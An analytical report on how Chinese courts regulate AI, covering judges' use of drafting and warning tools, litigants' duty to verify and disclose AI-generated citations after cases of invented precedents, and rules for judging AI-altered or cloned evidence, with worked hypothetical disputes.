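The SPC's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature in March 2026 that relying on algorithms could compromise judicial fairness, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). His warning has not yet become a detailed rule. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so they do not obviously cover a drafting tool that only judges can use. An appendix to the national AI Security Governance Framework recommends that people make the final decision at critical stages, which adds little to Article 5.

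Local guidance goes somewhat further. The Shenzhen court's guide to AI agents, written for both judges and the engineers who build for them, applies the auxiliary principle to software that chooses its own steps. Its warning that agents could hollow out judicial powers applies even to clerical work. Serving a thousand notices is routine, but an agent that also decides which defendants count as too hard to find is making procedural decisions. The guide is version 1.0 of a set of general standards, and a litigant would be unlikely to get a judgment overturned just by showing that the judge ignored it.

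The SPC's draft opinions will probably matter more. Participants at the two November meetings agreed that the tools should run inside the SPC's internal case-handling platform. Some officials wanted the draft's red lines and negative list in a separate chapter. Others wanted it to distinguish generative AI from "big data" AI and to state which kinds it regulates. This distinction would be useful because the two fail in different ways. A system that compares a ruling with past cases may push judges towards the average, while a language model may leave out a fact or make one up. Another proposal was for ethical tests before a system runs, monitoring while it runs and an evaluation afterwards. Legal Daily reported that one participant asked the SPC to consult more frontline judges, who will have to apply the final opinions.

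### A loan dispute from filing to judgment

An invented case shows what the auxiliary principle requires. Chen sues Wu in a district court. She has a signed IOU of 1 July 2025 for 200,000 yuan, due after a year with 18% interest, and she claims 236,000 yuan. Her bank record shows a transfer of only 180,000. Wu says Chen deducted 20,000 as advance interest, and he has a screenshot of a chat in which she seems to admit it. Chen says she gave him the remaining 20,000 in cash.

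Two rules affect how much Wu owes. Under the Civil Code, interest that a lender deducts in advance does not count as part of the loan. Courts also enforce interest on private loans only up to four times the one-year benchmark rate at the time of the contract. The benchmark was 3% in July 2025, so the ceiling is 12%. Wu therefore owes 224,000 yuan if Chen did hand over the cash and 201,600 if she did not, both less than 236,000.

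When Chen files, software can read her complaint, fill in the case data and suggest the simplified procedure, which courts use for straightforward disputes. The court has to decide whether that procedure fits the case. A loan dispute that looks simple because there is an IOU may not be if the parties disagree about whether cash changed hands. If the software has misjudged the case, the mistake will probably emerge early, when Wu objects to the procedure or the judge finds that one short hearing is not enough.

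A mistake in serving the papers can stay hidden for much longer. The tool may recommend an address or phone number for Wu, and the court must make sure it has served him there. If the address is out of date, Wu misses the hearing and the judge may rule in his absence. He may first hear of the case when the court freezes his bank account, and he then has to apply for a retrial.

Next the tool sorts the evidence and summarises the facts. A good tool would flag the mismatch between the IOU and the bank record and prompt for proof of the cash. If the tool is poor, it might copy the IOU, state that Chen lent Wu 200,000 yuan, and skip the screenshot because it is an image. A judge would miss that error by reading only the summary, but would see it by comparing the summary with the bank record. The judge has to examine the documents, hear what each side says about them and decide whether the screenshot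 is genuine.

At the hearing, the tool may suggest questions, such as where Chen got the cash and who saw her hand it over. The judge chooses which to ask and listens to the answers. Software can also produce the hearing record. In many southern accents, the Mandarin words for "four" and "ten" sound almost the same, so the software can record 40,000 yuan as 100,000. The parties read and sign the record, which gives them a good chance to catch such an error.

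An AI tool's search for law and similar cases may return judgments based on rules that have since changed. Until August 2020, courts enforced interest of up to 24% on private loans, so an older judgment may have correctly allowed 18%. Even if the tool describes that judgment accurately, the result can mislead the judge about Chen's loan. The judge needs to check the dates of the cases and the rule in force when the parties made their contract.

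Chen has to prove that she delivered the money. The judge must decide whether her story about the cash is highly likely to be true, and may not leave that decision to a tool. If the judge does not believe her story, the judge can instruct the tool to draft reasons for an award of 201,600 yuan, but must then compare the draft with the file, check the legal provisions and redo the calculation. An award of 236,000 yuan would be easy to spot. If the draft gave the right figure but said that Wu's account had been "consistent throughout", when he had changed it twice, the error would be harder to catch because it supports what the judge already thinks. Chen might notice it and raise it on appeal.

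Before or after the judge signs, software may flag the award as low because courts in most similar cases enforce the full amount on the IOU. The judge can cite the bank record to explain the difference. A division head may reasonably ask for that explanation, but Article 5 does not authorize the division head or the software to replace the judge's finding with the average.

### Who answers for a mistake

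If the judge had adopted the faulty summary and ordered Wu to pay for money he never received, the judge would still be responsible for the judgment. 第一财经, in its coverage of the Shenzhen system, also stresses that only a judge can bear judicial responsibility. A judge cannot blame the software, just as litigants cannot excuse a false filing by pleading "AI hallucination", according to the SPC official Si Yanli, quoted by Southern Metropolis Daily in September.

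The practical meaning of this responsibility is less clear. The 2022 Opinions set no penalty for a judge who relies too heavily on a tool. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice concludes that the general rules in the Judges Law would apply. Each court has a committee that assesses its judges. Disciplinary committees at the SPC and provincial level consider whether a judge deliberately broke the law or, through gross negligence, gave a wrong judgment with serious consequences.

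Wu's case would probably not meet that threshold. Overlooking one bank transfer because a summary omitted it is careless, but it may not be gross negligence, and an appeal court can correct the error. The threshold makes sense, because judges who feared punishment for every reversal would decide timidly. But for most errors, responsibility under Article 5 therefore has modest consequences for the judge, and the litigant's main protection is the appeal. A judge who signed hundreds of drafts without opening the files would be more likely to meet the threshold, but only if someone discovered the practice.

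Zheng Xi also has a more basic objection, about responsibility. Chinese court reform rests on the slogan that those who hear a case should decide it and those who decide should be responsible. Holding judges responsible is fair only if they actually decide. If the tool, and the company behind it, in effect shaped the result, Zheng Xi expects everyone involved to blame someone else. The best available answer is to make sure that the judge really does decide, but his other objections put that in doubt.

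### Deference to a draft

People who see a suggested figure before making their own estimate tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Zheng Xi expects AI tools to have the same effect, and argues that over time judges could lose the confidence and the ability to decide alone.

Legal training does not remove the effect. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack gave German legal professionals a description of a shoplifting case and asked them to determine the prosecutor's demand by rolling a pair of dice, which were loaded to total either three or nine. Participants who rolled a three chose an average sentence of about five months, and those who rolled a nine chose about eight. Unlike a dice roll, a draft judgment usually contains real information, so a judge should give it some weight. The experiment makes it credible that an AI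 draft could influence a judge too much, but it did not test AI, and Liu and Li's experiment with judges had mixed results.

In Shenzhen, judges form a view of the outcome before they ask for a draft. This helps only at the drafting stage, because the same system has already summarised the facts and identified the points in dispute. If that summary had put the amount Chen lent at 200,000 yuan, the judge's own preliminary view would have started from that figure. Reading the main documents before the summary would be a better safeguard, though it would take up some of the time the tool is supposed to save.

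Defenders of the tools could also fairly point out that judges have always relied on other people's drafts. In Chinese courts, judges' assistants review files and write draft judgments, and they make mistakes too. An AI draft may well be better than a tired assistant's, but a national model could repeat one mistake everywhere, whereas different assistants make different mistakes. A participant at the November meetings praised the SPC's system because it could give parties in different regions equally good judgments, but it could also spread an error across those regions. An error that affected one in a hundred of the first-instance loan cases of 2025 would have reached nearly 48,000 judgments.

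Zheng Xi proposes training judges to recognise anchoring and to understand the limits of the tools. China has no unified national training on this. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice found that courts organise their own training, which varies by region and is generally optional. In November, participants told the SPC that its system demands more of judges and raises new questions about how to train young staff. The concern about young staff is justified, because a judge who has never written reasons without a model has less to compare its drafts with.

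### Pressure from departure warnings

A judge can ignore a bad draft in private, but a departure warning may go to the judge's superiors. Zheng Xi objects that this pushes judges towards the software's prediction. That objection is hard to answer from the 2022 Opinions, because they expressly approve of the practice. Article 10 lists departure warnings among the uses that courts should support, and Article 5 allows AI results to serve as a reference for supervision. The right to refuse a tool does not help much either, because the user of a warning system is the court leader who receives the alerts, not the judge it monitors.

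The reply is that a warning is not binding, and a judge who had good reasons can explain them. In Wu's case, the explanation would take two sentences and a copy of the bank record.

How convincing this is depends on what the court does after a warning. If the judge only has to give a short explanation, the warning takes a few minutes and may occasionally prevent an injustice. If the court counts warnings when it assesses its judges, even a judge with good reasons for an unusual ruling has a motive to avoid them, and the easiest way is to rule as the software predicts. The more judges conform, the more uniform the past cases become, and the more unusual the next departure will look. The SPC could reduce this risk in its new opinions by barring courts from using the number of warnings in performance reviews. It could also require courts to check a sample of rulings that caused no warning, since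 a judge who always follows the average will sometimes be wrong too.

### What the parties know

Chen and Wu may never learn that a tool summarised their evidence or drafted the reasons. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice notes that the 2022 Opinions do not specify whether courts must disclose their use of AI to the parties. The transparency principle in Article 6 mostly concerns examination by "relevant responsible" bodies. Article 6 also requires that, when a product comes into use, its capabilities and limits be explained plainly, but it does not require an explanation in each case. The 2026 Opinions, by contrast, require litigants to disclose their own use of AI.

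Zheng Xi considers the problem most serious in criminal trials. A defendant has the right to challenge the prosecution's evidence, which requires something definite to challenge and someone to question. When a tool influences the result and its algorithm and data are secret, the defendant has neither. Zheng mentions a Colombian judge who consulted ChatGPT and quoted the conversation in the judgment. The losing party could at least see what ChatGPT had contributed and challenge it on appeal.

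The case against disclosing AI use is reasonable for errors that appear in the judgment, such as a wrong interest rate, but weak for omissions. Judges do not tell the parties which textbook or assistant helped them, because what counts is the reasoning in the judgment, which the parties can appeal. If every judgment carried a notice about AI, losing parties might appeal against the tool instead of the decision. But Wu cannot tell from a judgment that the summary left out his screenshot, or that a search failed to return the one case in his favour.

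Existing procedure offers a partial remedy. Under the SPC's interpretation of the Civil Procedure Law, a court that identifies the points in dispute must ask the parties for their views on them. If the judge reads out an AI-generated list that omits the 20,000 yuan in cash, Wu can object on the spot, even if he doesn't know that AI produced it. Courts could also ask the parties for their views on the summary of the evidence. This would probably protect litigants better than a general notice that the court uses AI, because such a notice would soon apply to every case and litigants would learn nothing from it.

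Zheng Xi suggests that a company should have to disclose how its product works only where the product has a major effect on the fairness of a trial or on core rights. The court, the company and the affected person could sign a confidentiality agreement. This is workable for a sentencing tool with a fixed formula. But even with full access to a large language model, a defendant could not find out why it left a particular sentence out of its text, so a record of what the tool received and produced in the case would be more useful.

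### The companies behind the tools

Courts lack the engineers to build most of these systems alone, and Zheng Xi considers technology companies almost their only choice. Officially, the companies develop products, maintain systems and run platforms. He argues that in practice they also process the courts' data, control parts of the procedure and take part in decisions.

The first of these roles is easy to document. Huayu, a Beijing software company, has built more than 5,000 digital courtrooms and, by its own account, handles over 20,000 hours of audio and video from hearings every day. Court data can include fingerprints, DNA and the confidential deliberations of a panel. As an example of control over procedure, Zheng Xi cites a district court in Hefei that set up a joint service centre with iFlytek, with staff for electronic service, scheduling and taking records. Wu's case shows that a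 mistake in even a seemingly clerical task, such as serving papers, can deprive a defendant of the chance to be heard.

The claim that companies take part in decisions is more contentious. A company that designs a similar-case search decides what makes two cases similar, which influences the precedents a judge sees. Zheng Xi fears that a firm might design an algorithm to favour itself, or that a prejudiced engineer might build in hostility to a minority. He writes that machine judging has already led to serious injustice, but his source is ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, an American investigation of software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. He gives no Chinese case in which a supplier's design changed a judgment. Secret algorithms would make such a case hard to find, so the lack of an example is only weak evidence that this does not happen. Still, his argument here is about a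 risk, not an established pattern.

Under his remedy, "limited participation", companies would supply and repair technology but take no part in creating new legal rules, deciding guilt in criminal cases, or ruling on whether an official act was lawful. They would have no access to the most sensitive class of state data. Judges would take technical problems to the court's own technology department, so that a judge handling a case would not deal directly with company staff. He also wants a way to remove suppliers whose products fail, and competition between suppliers, which would give courts more power to demand better systems than they have when locked into one supplier.

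Zheng Xi would keep AI out of assessing evidence and finding facts until it is good enough to justify that use. These limits would fit well with Article 5, which he cites in support, but less well with Article 8, since the SPC already supports tools that review evidence and assist with rulings in every type of case. Read strictly, his proposal would rule out much of what the Shenzhen system does before a hearing.

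Using its own model addresses part of the objection to the SPC's system. The SPC describes the model as having independent intellectual property and runs it inside its internal platform, which one participant in November thought would keep contaminated information out. The model should also make courts less dependent on any single company's products. Zhang Linghan, whom Zheng Xi credits with an earlier warning about this dependence, was one of the scholars at the meetings. But it is still just as hard for the parties to find out how the system works, and the court that supervises every judge who uses the tool also controls its design.

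Liability remains a weak point under either arrangement. Zheng Xi accepts that AI development needs some tolerance for error, and proposes giving suppliers a defence if their product stays within an agreed error rate. Judges face discipline mainly for deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence. If a tool within the agreed error rate misled a reasonably careful judge about Chen's cash, neither the supplier nor the judge would be likely to face a penalty, and Wu would have to notice the mistake and appeal within 15 days.

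## Filing court papers prepared with AI

Parties and their lawyers are responsible for what AI writes in their court papers, much as judges are responsible for judgments they draft with it. Si Yanli, deputy head of the SPC's Research Office, explained the rule at the launch of the 2026 Opinions, in reply to a question from Southern Metropolis Daily. Anyone who files a pleading, case-search report or similar material generated with AI must first check carefully that the laws, judicial interpretations and cases in it are real and accurate, and must explain when filing how AI assisted. The filer is legally responsible for the content and cannot escape that responsibility by arguing that technology is neutral.

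The duty is in Part 4 of the Opinions, most likely in Article 19. Article 17 deals with fact-finding and Article 20 with crime, and the Supreme People's Court's summary of Part 4 lists the examination of evidence before misconduct by litigants.

A case-search report is a list of earlier rulings, usually with summaries, that a lawyer files to persuade the judge to decide the same way. These reports influence judges even though the cases in them are not binding. "Guiding cases" are a small set of rulings that lower courts should follow in similar disputes. Under SPC guidance from 2020, if a party relies on a guiding case, the judge must state in the judgment whether the court follows it and why. Judges can answer arguments from other cases more informally. An invented case therefore wastes the court's time and may mislead it.

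### What the duty covers

Si's wording leaves it unclear whether editing or translation help counts. The duty arises when a litigant uses AI to "generate" (生成) the material, the same verb People's Court Daily uses, but the litigant must then explain how AI "assisted" (辅助), which is a broader word. Writing in English, Zhao says the duty applies to parties who use AI to "prepare" filings, which would cover almost any use. Under the Chinese wording, a lawyer who writes a pleading and has a program correct the punctuation has not generated it with AI, while one who gives a chatbot six bullet points and gets back four pages clearly has.

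Most real use falls between these two. Other jurisdictions define more precisely which uses to disclose. The Planning Inspectorate's *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence*, which applies to planning appeals in England and Wales, asks people to disclose when AI was used to "create or substantially change" any part of a submission. Canada's Federal Court requires a declaration for AI-generated content, but not when AI suggests changes that a person then considers and makes by hand. Both tests are compatible with the word "generate", so Chinese courts could adopt either.

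Translation is closer to generation than editing is, because AI produces every word of the Chinese text. A party who files a foreign-language document in a Chinese court must attach a Chinese translation. If a debtor wrote "I can pay in June" and the program produced the Chinese for "I will pay in June", the translation has turned an offer into a promise. As Si described it, the verification duty focuses on laws, interpretations and cases, so it doesn't clearly cover a translated email. But she also said that litigants must screen all the evidence and other material they file. A careful lawyer would disclose a machine translation and have someone who reads both languages check it.

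Fa Xiaotao, a search tool that the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice lists among those defence lawyers use, takes a description of the facts and reports how many similar cases there are, which courts heard them, and what share succeeded. A program like this retrieves judgments instead of composing them, so it is less likely to produce a fictitious one. But Si expressly named case-search reports, so a lawyer who files the tool's output as a report would be unwise to rely on that distinction.

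The duty should apply even in a lawsuit that has nothing to do with AI. A divorce lawyer whose chatbot invented a case could argue otherwise because, according to their preamble, the Opinions are meant to guide courts in trying disputes that involve AI. But the case that best illustrates the problem was an ordinary dispute over shares, and Si spoke of litigants in general. Even if a court accepted the lawyer's argument, the Civil Procedure Law requires good faith in every civil case.

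In criminal cases, the wording may exempt prosecutors from the disclosure duty. The Criminal Procedure Law uses the same term, "litigation participants", and its definition includes defendants, defence lawyers, witnesses and interpreters but not prosecutors. If courts apply the duty to criminal trials and follow that definition, a defence lawyer would have to disclose an AI-drafted argument but a prosecutor would not. Prosecutors also use AI, and in April 2025 those in Anhui Province launched a system that helps them draft documents and recommends statutes. The Opinions are mainly about civil disputes, so the SPC may not have had this situation in mind.

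### The Tongzhou case

In 2025 the Tongzhou District People's Court in Beijing heard a dispute over a nominee shareholding, an arrangement in which one person pays for shares and another is registered as their owner. The plaintiff's lawyer, whom Southern Metropolis Daily identifies only by the surname Yang, supported the argument with reference cases that AI had made up.

Yang had sent the cases to the judge in a written submission after the hearing. Supposedly, one was published by the SPC and another came from the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court. As Yang described them, their facts and reasoning closely matched the dispute. The judge looked them up and found that the case number Yang had given belonged to a real case with entirely different facts. Yang then admitted describing the dispute to an AI model, asking it for cases and pasting the answer into the submission without checking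 it.

In its judgment, the court seriously criticised Yang's conduct. The case later entered the People's Court Case Database, so other judges have a model for dealing with the same problem.

The close fit is typical of hallucinated cases. A lawyer who searches real judgments usually finds cases that only partly help, with an awkward fact or a different contract term. A language model given the client's story can produce a case with the same facts and the outcome the client wants. A perfect match should therefore make a lawyer more suspicious, but under time pressure it tends to make them less so.

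Other courts besides Tongzhou have had this problem. Si said that courts had found a number of invented cases that parties or their representatives had filed without fully checking them, and that the press had covered such incidents extensively in January 2026. She gave no total, and any total would be too low, because a court discovers an invented case only if somebody looks it up. A judge who already finds an argument unpersuasive has little reason to look up the cases behind it.

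### The Xiamen Maritime Court's earlier rules

The Xiamen Maritime Court, which hears shipping and maritime trade cases in Fujian Province, acted about a year before the SPC. In a 2025 civil ruling on a lawyer's use of AI, it required lawyers to disclose such use fully. It then issued its *Guidelines for Litigation Participants' Use of Artificial Intelligence (For Trial)*, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. The guidelines are addressed to everyone who takes part in a case, not only lawyers.

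The national rule resembles Xiamen's in requiring disclosure from lawyers and non-lawyers alike. But Xiamen's ruling required full disclosure of the use of AI, which on its face includes research and editing, whereas the national requirement starts with AI-generated material. A lawyer who used AI only to summarise a ship's log, then wrote the pleading unaided, would have to disclose that under the Xiamen ruling but probably not under the national rule. Unlike the Xiamen ruling, the national rule also ties disclosure to a duty to check the authorities before filing. The duty to check matters more than the breadth of the disclosure, because a lawyer could disclose every use of AI and still file an invented case.

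Xiamen's guidelines apply only in its own courtroom, and a local court cannot use guidelines to create new penalties. The guidelines did show that a court could ask for disclosure without waiting for legislation. Xiamen could probably keep asking for more detail than the SPC's new national rule requires, since fuller disclosure does not conflict with that rule. But lawyers who appear in several provinces would find it easier if every court asked for the same statement.

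### Ten authorities in one filing

A hypothetical filing illustrates how much work the duty involves. Song says she paid for 30% of a company whose shares are registered in Gao's name, under an agreement they signed in March 2025. Her lawyer, Lin, asks an AI model for a written argument with supporting authorities. The model's draft cites ten, and Lin checks each one before filing.

| No. | What the draft cites | How Lin checks it | What Lin finds |
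|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Civil Code, Article 143, on when a legal act is valid | National People's Congress online law database | Correct |
| 2 | Civil Code, Article 509, on performing contracts | Same database | Correct |
| 3 | Company Law, Article 32, on the register of shareholders | Same database, with the date of the version | Out of date: the rule is now in Article 56 |
| 4 | SPC's third interpretation of the Company Law, Article 24, on nominee shareholdings | Official text and its dates of validity | Correct, and in force when the parties signed |
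| 5 | An SPC guiding case | SPC's list of guiding cases, then the full text | Real and relevant |
| 6 | A reference case | People's Court Case Database | Real and relevant |
| 7 | A high court judgment, with a quotation | Full text on China Judgements Online | Real, but the quotation is the losing party's argument |
| 8 | An intermediate court judgment | Search by case number | The number belongs to a dispute over property management fees |
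| 9 | A district court judgment | Not online, so Lin asks a lawyer who acted in the case for a copy | Real |
| 10 | An SPC judgment | Case number, party names and key phrases in several databases | No trace |

The third error is easy to make because China's revised Company Law, which took effect in July 2024, renumbered the articles. A model trained on years of older judgments may well give the old number. Article 32 still exists but now lists what a company must register, so Lin has to read the article, not just confirm that it exists, to catch the mistake.

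The seventh is harder to catch. Chinese judgments set out each side's arguments before the court's view, and a model can easily attribute a sentence to the wrong speaker. A program that checks only whether the case exists would miss this error.

The ninth and tenth show why failing to find a case does not prove that it is false. Courts publish far fewer judgments online than they did around 2020, so a real one may be missing. Lin could keep the ninth because a colleague supplied a copy. For the tenth, searching the case number finds nothing, and Lin has found nobody who has seen the judgment. It is safest to delete it, along with the eighth. The deletions barely weaken Song's claim, which rests on the Civil Code and the SPC's interpretation, not on similar cases.

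At ten minutes for each authority, the checks take an hour and forty minutes. That may offset much of the time Lin saved by using AI, though Lin would also have needed to read the authorities if he or she had found them by hand.

The SPC's account of the duty includes no set wording for the disclosure. A useful disclosure might read: "I used a generative AI model to search for authorities and draft the legal argument in parts 2 and 3. I wrote the account of the facts myself. I have read every authority cited in full and checked it against an official text or a copy of the judgment." It should also name the model and the date of use, in case the court has questions later. It need not include Lin's whole conversation with the model, which may contain things Song told her lawyer in confidence. A bare note that "AI assisted in preparing this document" would arguably meet the duty, but it would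 not help the judge decide what to check.

Suppose Lin skipped the checks, filed all ten, and Gao's lawyer reported that numbers 8 and 10 did not exist. The judge would ask Lin for an explanation. Lin should immediately withdraw both, correct numbers 3 and 7, and admit what happened. The judge would disregard the invented cases and use the agreement, the payments and the law to decide whether Song owns the shares. Rejecting her claim because her lawyer was careless would be wrong, since the invented cases have no bearing on who paid for the shares.

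Lin's position would be worse if the filing had included the disclosure above, because Lin would then have told the court that somebody had read and checked all ten authorities when nobody had. Lin could still claim to have believed that the cases were real, but could hardly claim to have believed that anyone had checked them.

### Penalties for carelessness

Deliberate deception with AI can lead to a fine, detention or prosecution. Si said only that a litigant who submits a false citation without checking it bears responsibility "in accordance with the law". Existing law has few provisions for this situation.

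Article 114 of the Civil Procedure Law, which Si cited for AI-forged evidence, covers people who forge or destroy important evidence. It does not fit Lin's conduct well, because a precedent is a legal argument, not proof of a fact, and Lin did not intend to forge anything. A court could try to stretch the article to cover gross carelessness, but a penalty needs a firmer legal basis, which the Opinions cannot provide.

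Judges therefore have to rely mainly on softer measures. The most obvious is criticism in the judgment, as in Tongzhou. Published judgments normally name the lawyers and their firms, so clients and colleagues can find the criticism, but it has less effect if the court doesn't put the judgment online. A court can also send a "judicial suggestion", a formal recommendation, to the bar association or to the local justice bureau, which licenses lawyers. The Lawyers Law provides for suspension when a lawyer deliberately submits false evidence, but again that does not cover carelessness. The bar association has more freedom because it can reprimand members for poor work.

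Financial liability may be the more effective deterrent. If a lawyer's fault causes a client loss, the Lawyers Law requires the firm to compensate the client, and the firm can recover the money from the lawyer if the fault was deliberate or grossly negligent. Song would first have to show a loss, which is difficult if the court decided her case correctly. If Gao's lawyer spent three hours looking for cases that did not exist, Gao might ask for those fees. SPC guidance from 2016 allows courts to support such a request when a party has clearly abused its procedural rights. One unchecked filing probably falls short of abuse, but a second after a warning would come much closer.

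Courts in some other countries have more ways to respond when lawyers cite invented cases. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 for submitting a filing with invented cases and standing by those cases after the court questioned them. In June 2025, England's High Court listed responses ranging from public criticism and costs orders to reporting a lawyer to the regulator or, in the worst cases, the police.

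Criticism seems enough for a lawyer who makes this mistake once and admits it immediately, as Yang did when asked. It is a weak response to a firm that files dozens of unchecked documents a week and accepts an occasional rebuke as part of doing business. The SPC could deal with such firms without new legislation by asking courts to report repeated cases to the bar association.

### Litigants without a lawyer

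Many people in Chinese civil cases have no lawyer, and a chatbot may be the only help they can afford. The SPC has not exempted them from the duty. In a small case, they can meet most of it as long as courts apply it sensibly.

A woman might ask a chatbot to write a complaint seeking the return of 6,000 yuan she paid in advance to a decorator who never started work. The chatbot might draft a claim for 12,000 yuan under Article 587 of the Civil Code, which generally requires someone who takes a deposit and then fails to perform to return double the amount, and cite two court cases.

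She can check the article in the free official database, where she will find that it is real. She can search for the two cases in the People's Court Case Database, which is also free, and should delete any she cannot find. Deleting both would not harm her case, because the judge is responsible for finding and applying the law, and her complaint needs only her claim, the facts and her evidence. She should check the dates and amounts most carefully, since she knows them better than any judge or chatbot. She can complete the disclosure by adding a sentence at the end stating that she used AI to draft the complaint.

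She may still have claimed too much. Chinese has two identical-sounding words for such a payment, 定金 and 订金. The first normally means a deposit covered by the double-return rule, and the second usually means a simple advance. If her receipt uses the second, she will probably get back only 6,000 yuan. Only someone with legal knowledge is likely to notice the difference. Her citation was genuine and accurate, so she has not broken the duty to verify. She has made a weak legal argument, as litigants also do without AI, and the court should reject her claim to the extra 6,000 yuan.

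Courts could reasonably expect more of lawyers, who have training and access to commercial databases and whose clients pay them to know whether a case exists. An unrepresented person who cites one invented case should get an explanation and a chance to correct the document. Punishment would make sense only if that person kept relying on the case after learning that it was invented.

The SPC's judicial AI platform is meant eventually to answer the public's simpler legal questions, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. If a litigant copies a wrong article number from a court's own chatbot, the duty to verify, as worded, still applies, but a judge could hardly criticise her for trusting the chatbot.

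### Whether disclosure helps the judge

A judge has to get the law right whether or not a party used AI, so disclosing its use seems pointless for legal citations. Whether a cited case is real and useful doesn't depend on whether a lawyer or AI supplied it. As AI drafting becomes normal, judges would also learn very little from a notice that appears on nearly every filing.

Careful lawyers are the most likely to disclose that they used AI, and they have probably checked their citations too. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer without reading it may not bother to disclose it. If judges treat disclosed filings with more suspicion, they will spend time on the wrong documents and give lawyers a reason not to disclose.

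English reformers have concentrated on evidence instead. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, ran a consultation that closed in April 2026. According to Whittaker's *Court documents and AI*, the council proposed that lawyers should declare their use of AI essentially only where it generated evidence that the court is asked to rely on. This limit is sensible because a judge can look up a case in minutes but cannot tell from a fluent witness statement which words came from the witness. The Planning Inspectorate asks about AI use because its inspectors need to understand the source and handling of the material they assess, and that reason is also strongest for factual material.

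Still, judges may not have time to check everything, even though they must. Shenzhen's judges handled about three cases per working day in 2025, which left them well under three hours for each. If each side filed ten authorities and the judge spent five minutes on each one, checking them all would take an hour and forty minutes. Few cases involve that many authorities, but in those that do, judges will check a sample or only the ones that seem decisive. A disclosure that identifies the AI-written parts can help them choose which to check.

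The SPC could make this easier by having software compare case numbers with court records as documents arrive through its national platform. This would work even on filings made without any disclosure. It would catch Lin's eighth and tenth authorities within seconds, even if the judgments were not public, but someone would still have to read the seventh.

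## Presenting and examining evidence that AI made or altered

No register of genuine recordings exists, so a recording can't be checked the way software can check a case number against court records. When a defendant says that the voice on the plaintiff's audio file is a clone, the court has to work out where the file came from and how far to trust it. According to People's Court Daily, the technical nature of AI disputes has made it much harder to find the facts and examine the evidence, and the procedural part of the 2026 Opinions responds to this.

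### What the Opinions add

The provisions on examining evidence are in Part 4 of the Opinions, most likely in Article 18. The Supreme People's Court describes this part as "exploring and improving" the rules for establishing facts and examining evidence, and Zhao describes it as guidance for evaluating AI-generated evidence. Neither mentions any kind of evidence that courts must reject simply because AI made it.

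A blanket ban on AI-made evidence would be surprising in a policy document, because a binding text already sets the rule on exclusion. Under the SPC's interpretation of the Civil Procedure Law, a court may not rely on evidence if someone created or obtained it by seriously infringing another person's rights, breaking a legal prohibition, or seriously offending public order and morals. AI-made evidence can be excluded under this rule, as can a secretly filmed video, but the use of AI is not itself a ground for exclusion.

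The duty to disclose AI-generated material and make sure it is accurate needs careful reading when the material is evidence. A woman who files a deepfake of herself to complain about it is filing false content, so the duty can sensibly require only that she identify it as a fake. For other evidence, a party could usefully explain which tool it used, what it put into the tool, what the tool changed and where the original is.

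The SPC also says that Part 4 covers the use of AI to gather evidence improperly, which bears on legality. One example might be using AI to trace and analyse someone's phone number, accounts and public posts in order to pry into private matters, which Article 5 of the Opinions treats as an invasion of privacy. Suppose a husband in a divorce case runs three years of his wife's public posts through an AI tool, which infers that she is seeing a particular doctor. He would argue that he was looking for proof, not prying. The judge would have to decide whether he infringed her privacy and, if so, whether the infringement was serious enough to exclude the result.

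Courts still turn to two older SPC texts for the detailed tests of authenticity: the 2019 provisions on evidence in civil litigation and the 2021 rules on online litigation. Unlike the Opinions, both are judicial interpretations that judges can cite as a basis for a ruling.

### The rules for electronic data

Chinese courts apply the rules for electronic data to any electronically stored recording, including a voice message. The party must supply the original. A copy counts as an original if the data's maker produced it and it matches the original, and so does a printout taken directly from the data. Article 93 of the 2019 provisions lists the factors a court should consider together when it judges authenticity.

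| Factor in Article 93 | What a judge might ask about a recording on a phone |
|---|---|
| Complete and reliable hardware and software | Does the phone work properly, and is the app an unmodified version? |
| Normal operation, or the effect of any fault | Could a crash have cut or damaged the file? |
| Effective means of detecting errors | Would the system have noticed a corrupted file? |
| Complete storage, transmission and extraction by reliable methods | Is this the whole recording, and how did it get from the phone to the court? |
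| Formation in the normal course of dealings | Does the recording fit into an ordinary conversation between these people? |
| A suitable person storing, sending or extracting the data | Did a neutral specialist copy the file, or the party who benefits from it? |
| Anything else that affects integrity or reliability | Are there traces of editing or voice-cloning software? |

The court can also order an appraisal or inspect the data itself.

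Most of these factors concern whether a file has changed since it was created, which made sense when the usual forgery was an edited chat or a spliced recording. But a voice clone that is generated on a well-maintained computer and never altered passes the first four tests as easily as a real recording does. Only the last three factors help much in deciding whether a person ever spoke the words, so a court that suspects a clone should give them more weight than their place in the list suggests.

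Article 94 adds five situations in which a court may presume that electronic data is authentic unless there is enough evidence to rebut this: the data harms the case of the party who submitted or kept it, a neutral platform that records and stores such data supplied or confirmed it, it arose in normal business, someone kept it as an archive, or the parties had agreed how to store, send or extract it. If a notary has certified the content, the court must accept it unless contrary evidence is strong enough to overturn it.

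The first presumption remains reasonable, since people rarely use AI to fake a recording of themselves admitting a debt. The others need more caution. A messaging platform may be able to confirm which account sent a message, but not who was speaking. Many companies now use AI to summarize customer calls in the normal course of business, and a summary stating that a customer "agreed to the new price" may be an authentic company record of something the customer never said. If the recording still exists, the judge should listen to it. A notary who watches someone open a file can certify what appeared on the screen, but not who made the file.

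### What a blockchain record proves

To store evidence on a blockchain, a platform usually runs the file through a program that calculates a hash, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. It then records the hash and the time in a ledger that many computers hold. If anyone later alters even a fraction of a second of the audio, the file's hash will no longer match the recorded one.

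Under Article 16 of the online litigation rules, if the technical check shows a match, a court may find that nobody has altered the file since it went onto the blockchain, though the other side can produce evidence to the contrary. If that side has reasonable grounds to doubt that the file stayed unaltered after storage, the court considers factors such as the platform's technical standards and its ties to the party who used it.

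None of this establishes that the file was genuine before it was stored. A recording of a cloned voice can have a flawless storage record. Article 18 of the same rules covers challenges to a file's authenticity before storage. The opponent has to give evidence or reasons, and the court may then require the party who filed the recording to prove where it came from, how it was created and how that party kept it before storage. If that party can neither prove nor reasonably explain this, and no other evidence supports the file, the court will not accept it as authentic.

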